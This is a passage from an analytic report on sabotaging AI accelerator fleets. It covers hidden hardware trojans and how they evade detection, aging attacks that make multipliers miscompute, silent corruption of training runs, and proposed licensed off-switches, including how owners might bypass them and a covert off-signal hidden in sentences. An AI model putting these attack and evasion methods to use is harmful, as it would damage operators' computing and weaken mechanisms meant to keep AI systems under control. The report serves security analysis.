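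For the case study, the team simulated a trojan that a foundry might add to the mor1kx, an open-source processor with 158,265 logic gates. They did not manufacture a chip. A few particular instructions, taking 20 clock cycles in all, set off the trigger. The payload then holds the program counter, the register that contains the address of the next instruction, at zero. The processor does no more useful work until somebody restarts it.

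Gohil and colleagues tried their trojans against eight published detection methods, four that look for wrong outputs and four that look for unusual electrical activity. On the mor1kx processor, 87 of 100 got past every output test the team ran on it, compared with 1 of 100 randomly chosen trojans. The electrical results are less impressive than the paper's headline figure, which is that its trojans were on average 211 times better at avoiding the best of those methods. Nearly all of this average comes from one encryption circuit, where the ratio was 1,668. On the mor1kx, the team's trojans caused somewhat more detectable activity than the random ones, although about 97 per cent stayed below the usual detection threshold. A separate simulation of power use was more favourable to the attacker.

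Hidden circuitry can also pass a set of tests more easily than it can avoid triggering by accident in a fleet. For the mor1kx, a signal counted as rare if it took its unusual value less than once in 10,000 cycles. Four independent signals at that limit would coincide once in 10<sup>16</sup> cycles. At 1.7 gigahertz, that is once in 68 days on a single chip, or once every five minutes across 20,000 chips. The chosen combinations should be rarer than this, and an attacker could add more signals, but the paper includes no evidence from years of varied work.

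Gohil and colleagues propose two defences. The first is to pack the layout more tightly, so that a foundry has no room for extra gates, but they note that real processors rarely fill more than 70 per cent of the available space, because engineers need the rest for late corrections. The second, which they left for future work, is to restructure a design so that its rare signals occur together more often, which would make hidden triggers easier to set off in tests. They also released their trojans so that other researchers could test new detection methods on harder cases. They wanted to train a defending program against the attacking one.

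### Stopping or slowing a whole chip

Stopping a chip takes little circuitry because its billions of transistors depend on a few shared controls, and a payload only has to interfere with one of them. The clock signal times each step, the reset signal returns circuits to a starting state, and the power controls set their voltage and speed. In A2, a single gate added to one register's reset line was enough to change that register.

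Slowing a chip may be just as simple. Accelerators already reduce their clock speed when they get too hot or draw too much power, and a payload could trigger the same slowdown under normal conditions, much as altered firmware could. A payload might also delay data moving between the chip and its memory, leaving the arithmetic circuits idle for longer.

An operator would very easily notice a simultaneous stop, since thousands of chips do not fail together by chance. The cause might still be a power fault, a network problem or a bad software update, all of which are more common than sabotage. The operator would check for these and restart the chips. Restarting would end a stop like the one in the mor1kx, unless the signal came again. That might well happen if the signal was in the job itself, because many operators automatically restart a failed job with the same program and data.

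A payload that permanently damages chips would be far worse for the operator, but it would also leave thousands of dead chips for laboratories to examine. That evidence may not matter to an attacker who wants to stop a rival's computing only once, for example at the start of a war, and does not mind being found out a month later. The attacker would care more about whether the trojan worked the first time, since they could not have rehearsed it on the real fleet.

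A slowdown needs fewer chips, because one chip running 10 per cent slow can hold back a thousand others in the same training job by nearly as much. If a fleet runs 20 jobs, 20 slow chips, one in each job, could slow all of them. But it would be hard to make a trojan in silicon activate in only one chip per job, and the operator can swap a slow chip for a spare. If every chip slowed down together, swapping would not help, but the operator would see the whole fleet's output drop at once.

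### From small processors to accelerators

If a logic gate has four transistors on average, the mor1kx has roughly 630,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, more than 100,000 times as many. This makes it easier to hide a trojan, because a circuit of the same size takes up a much smaller share of the chip and the attacker has more rare signals to choose from. Yang and colleagues expected something similar for the complex processors in PCs and servers. They thought controlling the trigger would be the hard part, because such processors have several units that can do the same work, and the attacker's instructions might go to one without the trojan.

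This problem is greater in an accelerator. The mor1kx stops if its one program counter sticks, whereas a large GPU has over a hundred cores, each running many threads. Freezing one core would probably crash one job, after which the driver could reset the chip. Manufacturers also switch off defective cores before sale, so a trojan in one specific core would be useless in some chips. An attacker would have to reach the shared controls to stop the whole accelerator. These make up a small part of the design, and engineers check them with particular care because an accidental error there would ruin the product.

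The laboratory results are also weak evidence of reliability at scale. Ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, and a trigger that relies on leaking charge will vary from chip to chip. A 74 per cent success rate would still be enough to cripple a fleet. The more serious risk for the attacker is that the trigger fires too early, and five test programs cannot show that it will not fire during years of running other people's workloads.

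Rekhi and colleagues rank the company that designs the accelerator as the most dangerous party. It is also best placed to overcome these obstacles, because its engineers know where the shared controls are and what software customers will run. According to the review of defences, a company is unlikely to sabotage its own product. That seems right in peacetime, though a government could put heavy pressure on the company in a crisis. An employee acting alone would have to get the change past colleagues who review and test the design.

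An outside firm that supplies a block for clock or power control would also be close to the circuits that could stop or slow the chip. The chip's designer can check such a block for logic that almost never affects the output. FANCI, a tool that does this, flagged at least one suspicious wire in every trojan from a standard collection of examples, but Gohil and colleagues cite later trojans that evade it by spreading the trigger over several parts of the circuit. A supplier of an unrelated block could probably crash the functions that use it, but might find it hard to do more.

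A foundry would first have to work out the design from the layout. Both A2 and ATTRITION assume that an attacker at the foundry can do this. Yang and colleagues had an easier task because they prepared the OR1200's layout themselves and knew which wire was which. They accept that a foundry would find it harder, and mention that a partner on the design team could supply the missing information. To build a reliable kill switch into a chip with 80 billion transistors, a foundry would probably need such a partner, or years of work on a design that its customer replaces every year or two.

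## Judging whether chips could be made to wear out or miscompute

An attacker who made chips wear out early would not need a trigger, which is the hardest part of a hidden kill switch to get right. Every chip slows down with use, and a change during design or manufacture could speed this up so that the chip fails or miscomputes after months or years of ordinary work. Simulations suggest that this is possible for small circuits, but it looks like a weak way to attack a fleet because it is slow and the attacker cannot choose when the chips fail. A payload that puts errors into a training run could do more harm, although most such errors either have no lasting effect or crash the job.

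### How transistors wear out

A transistor is an electrical switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. A very thin layer of insulating oxide separates the gate from the silicon below. Four processes slowly damage the transistor or the wires around it.

The best-studied aging mechanism is negative-bias temperature instability (NBTI). It affects PMOS transistors, which turn on when their gate receives a 0 and make up roughly half of an ordinary logic circuit. While a PMOS transistor is on, electric charge gets trapped at the boundary between the silicon and the oxide, which raises the transistor's threshold voltage. Some of the charge escapes once the transistor turns off, so the damage partly reverses. Heat greatly speeds up the degradation.

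Hot carriers are electrons that a strong electric field has accelerated enough to lodge in the oxide. They also raise the threshold, mostly in transistors that switch often. Oxide breakdown happens when enough defects build up in the insulating layer to form a conducting path, which short-circuits the transistor. In electromigration, a dense current pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks or touches its neighbour. *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) describes all four as possible means of attack. Manufacturers normally keep these processes slow enough for a chip to last more than ten years.

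### Missed timing and guard bands

As the threshold voltage rises, the transistor passes less current and takes longer to switch. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) treats the delay as inversely proportional to the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold, and puts the rise in threshold at about 50 millivolts over ten years. If a chip runs at 0.8 volts and its threshold starts at 0.3, that rise shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.45 volts and makes the delay 11 per cent longer. At a supply of 0.6 volts, the same rise would make the delay 20 per cent longer.

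A slower circuit can give wrong answers because a signal has to pass through a chain of gates and reach a register within one clock cycle. If it arrives late, the register keeps its old value and the chip continues computing with the wrong value, often without reporting an error.

Designers therefore run the clock slower than a new chip would allow, leaving a margin called a guard band. If the slowest chain of gates takes 1,000 picoseconds when new, a 10 per cent guard band means a clock period of 1,100 picoseconds. *MAGIC* (Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues, 2015) gives 5 to 10 per cent as the usual range. Wider guard bands would make chips last longer, but the chips would be slower from the first day.

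The damage from NBTI grows with roughly the sixth root of time:

ΔV = A × t<sup>1/6</sup>

Here ΔV is the rise in threshold voltage, t is the time in use, and A depends on temperature, supply voltage and the share of the time the transistor is on. By this rule, half of the ten-year rise happens in the first eight weeks.

Under this rule, a chip's life is also very sensitive to small changes in A. If A rises by 12 per cent, the guard band lasts half as long, and if A doubles, it lasts one sixty-fourth as long. This sensitivity can also help a defender, because widening a guard band from 10 to 11.2 per cent doubles the time it lasts.

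### A wiring change that speeds up wear

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this sensitivity in multipliers, which do most of an accelerator's work. A multiplier contains many full adders, small circuits that each add three bits. The order of the three inputs doesn't affect the sum, so an attacker can swap two input wires without changing any result. But the swap changes which transistors spend most of their time switched on. If those transistors lie on one of the multiplier's slowest paths, that path will miss its timing sooner.

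The attacker in this scenario is a foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks that rewires some adders before manufacture. The company that designed the chip then tests it, gets correct answers and sells it. An inspector would find no extra gates. The trojan has no trigger, so no test input could set it off early.

Heidary and Joardar simulated multipliers for 6- to 16-bit numbers in a 22-nanometre process, but did not build a chip. The multipliers were parts of a systolic array, the kind of multiplier grid used in Google's TPUs. The guard band covered the worst slowdown of an unaltered multiplier over four years. Rewiring every adder on the slowest path of an 8-bit multiplier added 29 per cent to its delay after four years in one common design, and 48 per cent in another. In the first design, 3 per cent of all possible multiplications then finished too late. Rewiring every adder in the multiplier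 raised this to 16 per cent, or to 35 per cent for 16-bit numbers.

Accuracy barely changed in the first years, while the guard band still covered the extra delay. After four years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51 percentage points for image classifiers, 26 points for a network that classifies graphs (here, the structures of chemical compounds), and 14 points for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The largest fall was 64 points.

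The transformer result is the most relevant to data centres but has the least evidence behind it. It comes from one model, BERT, classifying sentences as positive or negative. Random guessing gets half of those right, so BERT had less accuracy to lose than the image networks, which had to choose among ten or more classes. Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder language tasks. They tested only models that were already trained, so their results do not show how worn multipliers would affect training.

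### Earlier ageing attacks

Shiyanovskii and colleagues proposed in 2009 that an engineer at the foundry could make some or all of the chips on a wafer wear out in months or a few years by slightly altering the manufacturing process, for example by changing the amount of nitrogen near the oxide. The engineer would not need to understand the chip's design. Routine production tests would miss the change, because the chips work normally when new and a test that speeds up ageing takes days. A companion paper, *Hardware Trojan by Hot Carrier Injection* (2009), adds that an attacker at the design stage could put extra voltage on chosen transistors. Neither paper reports a test or simulation of such an attack.

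The group returned to the idea in *Process reliability based trojans through NBTI and HCI effects* (2010). When Heidary and Joardar simulated an attack of this type, it made 2 per cent of multiplications late after four years, compared with 16 per cent for their own attack. The comparison may be unfair to the older idea because they modelled it as a threshold voltage 10 per cent higher from the start, whereas the 2009 proposal was to leave the new chip normal and make it age faster.

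Two other attacks wear out an unaltered chip with software. Karimi and colleagues wrote a program that keeps the transistors on a processor's slowest path in the state that ages them most. In simulation, the path slowed by 10.9 per cent in one month and 16.8 per cent in six, enough to use up a typical guard band. But the program needs control of the operating system and has to run almost continuously for weeks. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that anyone monitoring the processor's workload would easily notice it.

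*Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access. In simulation, the attack program aged one path in a processor's multiply-and-add unit 7.1 times as fast as the average benchmark program did, which would cut a five-year life to about eight months. After two years of simulated ageing, the path was 13 per cent slower, more than the assumed guard band of 10 per cent.

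The 7.1 is high partly because some of the benchmarks used for comparison left the unit idle for long periods. The most demanding benchmark aged the path 3.4 times as fast as the average. Accelerators multiply almost constantly, so their designers presumably already allow for heavier wear. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, an attack through a cloud account would cost about $12,000 for eight months on one GPU, and about $120 million to wear out 10,000 of them. The attacker would also need a detailed circuit diagram of the GPU.

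### Obstacles in a real fleet

All of these results come from simulations, and the wear in Heidary and Joardar's looks fast. An earlier version of their work, *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, gives delay increases of 11 per cent after one month, 37 per cent after one year and 72 per cent after four. Under the sixth-root rule, the increase should grow by about half between one month and one year, but here it more than triples. Delay rises faster than the threshold when the threshold shift is large, but this explains only part of the difference.

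If real chips wear more slowly, the attack could still work, because designers would probably leave a smaller guard band too. But the damage would be easier to correct, since a small change in clock speed or voltage would be enough.

The delay is a bigger problem for the attacker. An operator who replaces accelerators after three years might never see an error that appears in the fourth. The attacker also cannot choose the date when errors begin, because wear depends on each chip's temperature, workload and small manufacturing differences. The chips in a fleet would probably develop errors over many months, only a few at first. Spares stored without power hardly age, so they would work normally when the operator installed them.

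Voltage and clock management could hide the wear or expose it. An accelerator that lowers its clock because of heat or a power limit gives its signals more time to arrive, and Karimi and colleagues note that their attack causes no errors at half the maximum speed. But a chip that lowers its clock usually also lowers its voltage, and a worn transistor loses more speed at low voltage. Sarmadi and colleagues simulated an image-recognition network built directly into hardware with too small a guard band. At 0.6 volts, fairly mild ageing halved its accuracy.

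Some designs measure their own wear and respond by slowing the clock or raising the voltage. An ageing attack on such a chip would reduce its speed or increase its power use before it caused wrong results, which would give the operator a warning.

Designers can also slow the wear itself. In *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (2026), Heidary and Joardar use a similar trick for defence. Multiplying −A by −B gives the same answer as multiplying A by B but stresses different transistors, so the chip can switch between the two to spread the wear. In simulation, this made multipliers last up to 75 per cent longer. Heidary and Joardar counted a transistor as worn out when its current had fallen by half, a much looser limit than the usual 10 to 25 per cent, so the gain in a real product could differ.

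### What faulty chips do to a training run

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. The model makes predictions (the forward pass), and the software then works backwards to find how to change each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce the error (the backward pass). Engineers watch the size of this error, called the loss, throughout a run. An attacker who wanted to spoil a model quietly would need miscalculations that make the weights worse while the loss still looks normal.

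The best evidence concerns natural defects. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the actual circuit design of Nvidia's H100, which the team's Nvidia members had access to. They collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output and kept those that the chip's own error checks would miss. They trained two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on 16 GPUs and inserted these patterns into the work of one GPU. They did this 7,664 times, varying how often the fault appeared, when it began and which calculation it affected.

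They judged each finished model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. A healthy run ended at 28.54, and repeated healthy runs differed by up to 1 per cent, so they counted only larger changes. For the smaller model, the results depended strongly on the number format:

| Number format | No measurable change | Changed perplexity | Crashed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
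| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Training tolerates rare faults. When errors occurred in 1 per cent of steps or fewer, the final perplexity matched that of a fault-free run. Training also tolerates most errors in the weight gradients, which determine how far each weight is adjusted. The system averages the gradients across all the GPUs, so one faulty GPU among 16 contributes only a sixteenth of the result, and the training method smooths out the remaining error over several steps.

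Frequent errors in calculations other than weight gradients can ruin a training run. Errors in the outputs of the forward pass, or in the signals the backward pass sends between layers, affect later calculations before any averaging takes place. Faults there caused crashes in about 60 per cent of runs, far more than equally frequent weight-gradient faults did. Damage became visible when errors occurred in at least 5 per cent of steps, and faults that began early in training did more harm than later ones.

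Many of the failing runs produced NaNs ("not a number" values), which appear when a calculation has no valid result. Training software commonly checks the loss for NaNs and skips the affected update. This let many of the FP16 runs recover after a spike in the loss. When NaNs occurred too often, the software skipped so many updates that the model stopped learning.

The third group of faults changes the outcome without a visible sign. In some runs, the loss settled above its normal level without a spike or a NaN. An engineer would notice only by comparing the loss with that of a healthy run, which a company training a new model does not have. In other runs, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy run. Even a tiny disturbance can lead training to different but equally good weights, but the larger models from these runs scored lower than healthy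 ones on two language tests. So did models that had apparently recovered from spikes.

Quiet damage was much less common than crashes. In FP16, about 60 per cent of the runs whose loss became invalid still finished, but with a worse perplexity. These runs make up most of the 11 per cent in the table. Only about 2 per cent of all runs had a changed perplexity without an invalid loss as a warning. With a fault in every step, the median FP16 run ended with a nearly normal perplexity of 28.58, but one in twenty ended above 192.

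A second study, *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found that an error's immediate effect on the loss is a poor guide to its lasting damage. The researchers inserted brief errors into two models of about the same size as the smaller GPT-2. Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers a language model uses to decide which earlier words matter, barely moved the loss at first but had the largest effect at the end. The study measured that effect against the differences between healthy runs, which ended within 0.0005 of each other in loss, so an effect many times larger than that can still make little practical difference.

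### From one faulty GPU to all of them

Averaging would protect the job much less if a payload put the same fault in every GPU. Averaging across thousands of chips would still partly cancel random errors, but not errors that always push a value in the same direction. Comparing a suspect GPU with its neighbours, a common way to find a faulty one, would also fail if they all produced the same error.

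Repeating the calculation might not help either. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) recomputed the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious, which limited the damage from occasional errors. Xia and colleagues calculated the queries and keys twice to protect them. Both methods work well when the error is unlikely to happen again, but a trojan that responds to particular data would give the same wrong answer both times. To catch it, the operator would have to repeat the calculation on a different type of chip.

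An attacker could also choose errors that natural defects rarely produce. Changing only the last few bits of a result would avoid most NaNs, but errors that small might just act as noise that training tolerates. Larger errors would do more damage but would be more likely to crash the run. The attacker would have to find an error size that harms training without crashing it, and do so without knowing the model, the number format or how the operator divides the work among chips. In FP8, almost no such size seems to exist, at least for faults like those that Tyagi and colleagues tested.

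Badly worn multipliers would probably cause too many errors to corrupt training quietly. In Heidary and Joardar's worst 8-bit case, one in six possible multiplications finished late after four years, so a training job on such chips would have errors in every step and would almost certainly fail visibly. Quiet corruption is more likely while only the first few paths have begun to miss their timing, and the attacker cannot control how long that period lasts.

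### What each slow payload would cost

At $2 per GPU-hour, a year of computing on 20,000 accelerators is worth about $350 million, so a payload that slowed them all by 3 per cent would waste only about $10 million a year.

Wear that appears in the fourth year costs the operator little if it replaces the chips in the third. If wear appeared in the first year, the operator could lower the clock speed while keeping the voltage up, though this may require new settings from the vendor. Allowing for 13 per cent more delay would reduce the speed by about 12 per cent and cost the operator about $40 million a year. That is much cheaper than replacing the chips, and the loss would give the operator a strong claim against the vendor. Oxide breakdown or electromigration would be more expensive, because lowering the clock speed cannot repair a short circuit or a broken wire.

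A single crash in training is usually cheap. If a job on 10,000 accelerators saves its progress every hour, a crash wastes half an hour on average, or about $10,000 of computing. Repeated crashes are more serious. A payload that crashed the job soon after every restart would in effect be a kill switch for training.

Quiet corruption could cost the most. A two-month run on those 10,000 accelerators would cost about $29 million, and if the errors began early, the saved copies of the model would contain the damage too. Once the operator discovered the problem, it might have to repeat the whole run and would need different chips. Testing the model on fixed language tasks throughout the run would limit the loss, because an operator who saw the scores fall behind after a week could stop before paying for the other seven or eight weeks.

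## Judging the openly proposed off-switches

The most detailed public engineering work on disabling many accelerators comes from proposals to do it openly. Under these proposals, AI chips would run only with regular permission from an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of governments, mainly to make stolen or smuggled chips useless. Nobody appears to have manufactured an accelerator with such a switch. But the designs give figures for its size, describe many of its weak points, and include enough detail to work out what would happen to a fleet that lost contact with the authoriser.

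### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block does some minor job that the chip needs, such as an addition or choosing which way to send a packet of data. It does this job only while it has some usage allowance left. The allowance is a stored number that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and the block tops it up as follows:

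1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes on to the authoriser.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The signed message is a licence that works only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature using a matching public key, which is part of its wiring.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
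5. The block subtracts one for every operation it performs, and halts its share of the chip's logic when the allowance reaches zero.

The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so an owner who takes the chip apart finds no secret that could be used to forge licences. Old licences cannot be reused because the block includes a new number, called a nonce, in each request. Even after 36 trillion licences, Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one at about 10<sup>-25</sup>.

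Checking signatures takes up most of a block's area. A published circuit does this with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and a random number generator can add as few as 70 more. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. At that size, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

To escape control, an owner would have to bypass most of these blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Suppose a bypass method works 99.9 per cent of the time, and the chip is usable only if the method works on all 10,000 blocks. The chance of success is then 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. But this assumes the attempts succeed or fail independently, and a flaw in the blocks' shared design could let the owner bypass all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip,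 including some that use different cryptography or none.

### Stopping when the messages stop

Petrie's design is a dead man's switch, which stops the chip when permission to run fails to arrive. He chose this because nobody can rely on an "off" message reaching a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A smuggler could block an "off" message by unplugging a cable, but with a dead man's switch, unplugging the cable would block the permission and make the chip stop.

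*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, takes the opposite approach. A trusted monitor sends the GPU a 64-byte message to disable or slow it. The GPU checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip and rejects repeats of old messages. This suits a data centre whose owner wants to stop a misbehaving AI model, because the owner will let the message through, but a chip that never receives the message keeps running.

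If many chips shared the secret key in Forzani's design, a thief who extracted it could probably switch them all off. In Petrie's design, a thief who stole the authoriser's key could keep chips running without permission but could not use the key to stop them. To stop them, an attacker would have to keep the authoriser from issuing licences or block their delivery.

### A faster version in firmware

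The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) had already proposed building such governance mechanisms into chips, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that needs no new silicon. It is called offline licensing because a chip can use a licence without an internet connection. The licence is a small signed file that allows one named chip a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup>, which would last 6.8 days at 1.7 gigahertz. When the cycles run out, the firmware halts the chip until it finds another valid licence.

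Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The first chips, including some already sold, could have it within a year. They would need signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and permanent memory that the owner cannot easily alter. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has all three. Petrie thought the work was probably simpler than what Nvidia did in 2021, when it made some graphics cards slow down when mining cryptocurrency. But a test driver that Nvidia released by mistake removed that limit from one card within weeks.

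The firmware version is easier to defeat because an attacker has far fewer parts to disable or bypass. An owner might interfere with the cycle counter or the halting mechanism, or find a bug in one signed release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges such licences very unlikely to hold against a state, though security cameras and other ways to reveal tampering might help. A smuggler has a harder task than a state laboratory, because a physical attack that works on one chip may be difficult to repeat on thousands.

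A chip can slow down when its licence expires instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for reduced capacity, and a RAND design cuts performance to 1 per cent, which would be about as bad as a shutdown for a large training job.

Operators would probably encounter the firmware version first, if they encounter either. Foster's planned bill on GPU licences would need some mechanism of this kind, and new silicon takes much longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years before enough chips have them.

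### Prototypes and slower alternatives

Ansari rates hardware off-switches as technically plausible but in need of more research. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described licensed chips as a proposal in September. Petrie and Peter Drotos have published code for a security-block architecture. Forzani went further than most proposals have, writing and testing circuit code for two open GPU designs. The added circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area and check each message in about 1,376 clock cycles, or under a microsecond at 1.7 gigahertz.

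*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three colleagues, also describes a different arrangement, in which a single "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and can enforce rules set by the chip's owner or by a group of states. One enclosure is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks. But Ansari points out that the processor becomes a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post from early 2026, developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but no projects were active when the post was written.

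Other engineers prefer to slow chips down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated four controls in the memory system of Nvidia's A100. One delays requests to the L2 cache, a memory that all the chip's cores share. When these requests took eight times as long, the main calculations in text generation lost 80 per cent of their speed, but those that process the user's prompt lost only 3 per cent. Shrinking the usable cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing more than text generation.

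The delay control needs about 10,700 flip-flops, which each store one bit. At roughly 24 transistors per flip-flop, that is about five millionths of the A100's 54 billion transistors. The control slowed six graphics, scientific and data-conversion programs much less than it slowed the language-model calculations. An operator who tested chips only with general-purpose benchmarks could therefore miss a hidden payload that worked the same way and cut text generation to a fifth of its normal speed.

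### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia objected in August 2025 that any built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It also cited as a warning the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted users' communications but gave the US government a way to read them. Petrie's 2025 paper does not mention Nvidia's statement, but it partly answers all three points.

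The answer to the single point of failure is to divide the power to issue licences among several parties. How well this works depends on how many of them must sign, and Ansari describes proposals for both majority and unanimous approval by governments. If any two of three parties are enough, a thief needs two keys to forge a licence, and two parties must refuse before a fleet stops. If all three must sign, forging is harder, but each party can stop the fleet alone. Suppose each party is unreachable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Licences would then be unavailable about 0.03 per cent of the time under the two-of-three rule and about 3 per cent of the time under the unanimous rule.

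To limit the damage from hackers, Petrie suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only one batch. Destroying every copy of a key would harm a legitimate operator more than theft, since a stolen key cannot stop a chip. The chips that depended on the destroyed key would never run again, because nobody can change the public key in their wiring. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. This gives thieves more targets, but requiring several keys for each licence makes any one key less useful to a thief. An attacker could also take the licensing service offline, so Petrie proposes making licences valid for days to allow time to restore it.

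The Clipper Chip is a weaker precedent than Nvidia suggests. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the government's access by trying forged values against a 16-bit check, which has only 65,536 possible results. The flaw let users escape control but gave outsiders no way to take control themselves. Petrie's blocks avoid that mistake because they use much longer numbers and have no secret to extract. The Clipper's commercial failure is more relevant, because few people wanted to buy a device with a government key in it, and the H20 dispute suggests that foreign buyers of AI chips feel the same way.

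Petrie's safeguards do little to stop an authoriser from refusing permission for political reasons, because the switch is designed to let it refuse. Nvidia compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Ansari also thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, since many states would not accept giving someone else that leverage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions licences that would let an outside party see how chips are used without being able to veto it. The outside party would then lose most of its leverage, but it would also be unable to switch the chips off.

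Faulty blocks are another remaining problem. A fleet of 20,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would contain 200 million blocks. If one block in ten million failed each day, and each failure made a chip unusable, the operator would lose 20 chips a day, which would double the ordinary failure rate in the invented fleet described earlier. A design mistake could be much worse because it might stop every chip. Petrie admits that flawed blocks could interrupt legitimate work and relies on the methods engineers already use to check other parts of a chip.

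Some operators would also worry about what the chips send out. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes, enough for roughly 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes at every renewal. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so the operator of an isolated data centre could not easily tell whether the blocks were leaking data. Petrie acknowledges this concern.

Overall, the designs address the fear of stolen keys fairly well, but they do much less for an operator mainly worried about depending on someone else's permission.

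### A week without the authoriser

Suppose that a fleet of 20,000 accelerators has Petrie's embedded blocks and uses seven-day licences, each with enough allowance for a week at full load. Then an attack on the authoriser's servers cuts off all renewals. The chips carry on working at first, and the only sign of trouble is that requests for new licences fail. How long the fleet lasts depends on how the operator had been renewing. The table gives the number of chips still running at full load:

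| Renewal pattern | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 6 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, six days before the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Once a week, spread evenly | 17,100 | 11,400 | 2,900 | 0 |
| Topped up every day | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

Daily top-ups are best for the operator, if the authoriser allows them. When weekly renewals are spread evenly, one chip in the fleet stops every 30 seconds on average, so a large training job would soon crash. The operator could move a job that needs half the fleet to the chips with the newest licences, where it could run for three and a half days. Pausing less urgent work would also help, because the blocks count operations, so a chip at half load would last about twice as long.

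The operator would have to avoid cutting the power, since the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip powers on. This conflicts with the earlier advice to power-cycle servers every few weeks to protect against hidden countdowns. Normally, each power cycle would only require a fresh licence, but during the outage it would disable the chip. If a storm cut both the electricity and the connection to the authoriser, and the backup power failed, the whole fleet would stop and stay off after the electricity returned.

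Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency routes. The nonces for this fleet would take up 3.2 gigabytes and the licences 12.8 gigabytes, assuming 64 bytes for each signature, so both would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The authoriser would need about five and a half hours to produce the 200 million signatures at 10,000 a second. If the chips lost power while the courier was away, they would probably generate new nonces and the trip would be wasted. If no route worked, the idle fleet would cost about $1 million a day at $2 per GPU-hour.

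With firmware licences, the operator might have a month's supply saved on disk. Petrie treats such stockpiling as a weakness because it would also delay a deliberate shutdown by a month. Any grace period for the operator delays the authoriser in the same way, so a seven-day licence could not stop a dangerous AI system within minutes. It would also be a poor weapon for a surprise attack, because the attacker would have to keep the licensing service down for days while everyone affected tried to restore it.

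### What carries over to a hidden switch

These designs confirm that a switch small enough to hide in an accelerator could still check digital signatures or slow text generation specifically. They also suggest a way to stop a whole GPU rather than just one core. The cores are copies of one design, so a circuit added to that design would appear in all of them. The chip's designer could add such a circuit, and perhaps so could the supplier of a circuit used in every core.

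The designs do not show that anyone could add such a switch in secret. Petrie's plan needs chip designers to make room for the blocks and test them, and a hidden switch would have to get past those same people. His blocks also exchange messages with the outside world every few days. A hidden dead man's switch would need similar traffic to go unnoticed, and one missed delivery could stop the fleet and reveal the switch. An attacker would almost certainly prefer a switch triggered by a date or an "off" signal, despite the difficulties of timing and delivery.

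Forzani tested a covert way to deliver an "off" signal by hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences, which the GPU has to run a language model to decode. But statistical tests could pick out the sentences, and the decoding program behaved differently from a model in normal use. An attacker would also have to get that program running on the fleet.

A hidden switch would be simpler in that it would not need the thousands of blocks in Petrie's design. He needs that many because he expects owners to try to remove them, and owners would not try to remove a circuit they did not know about.

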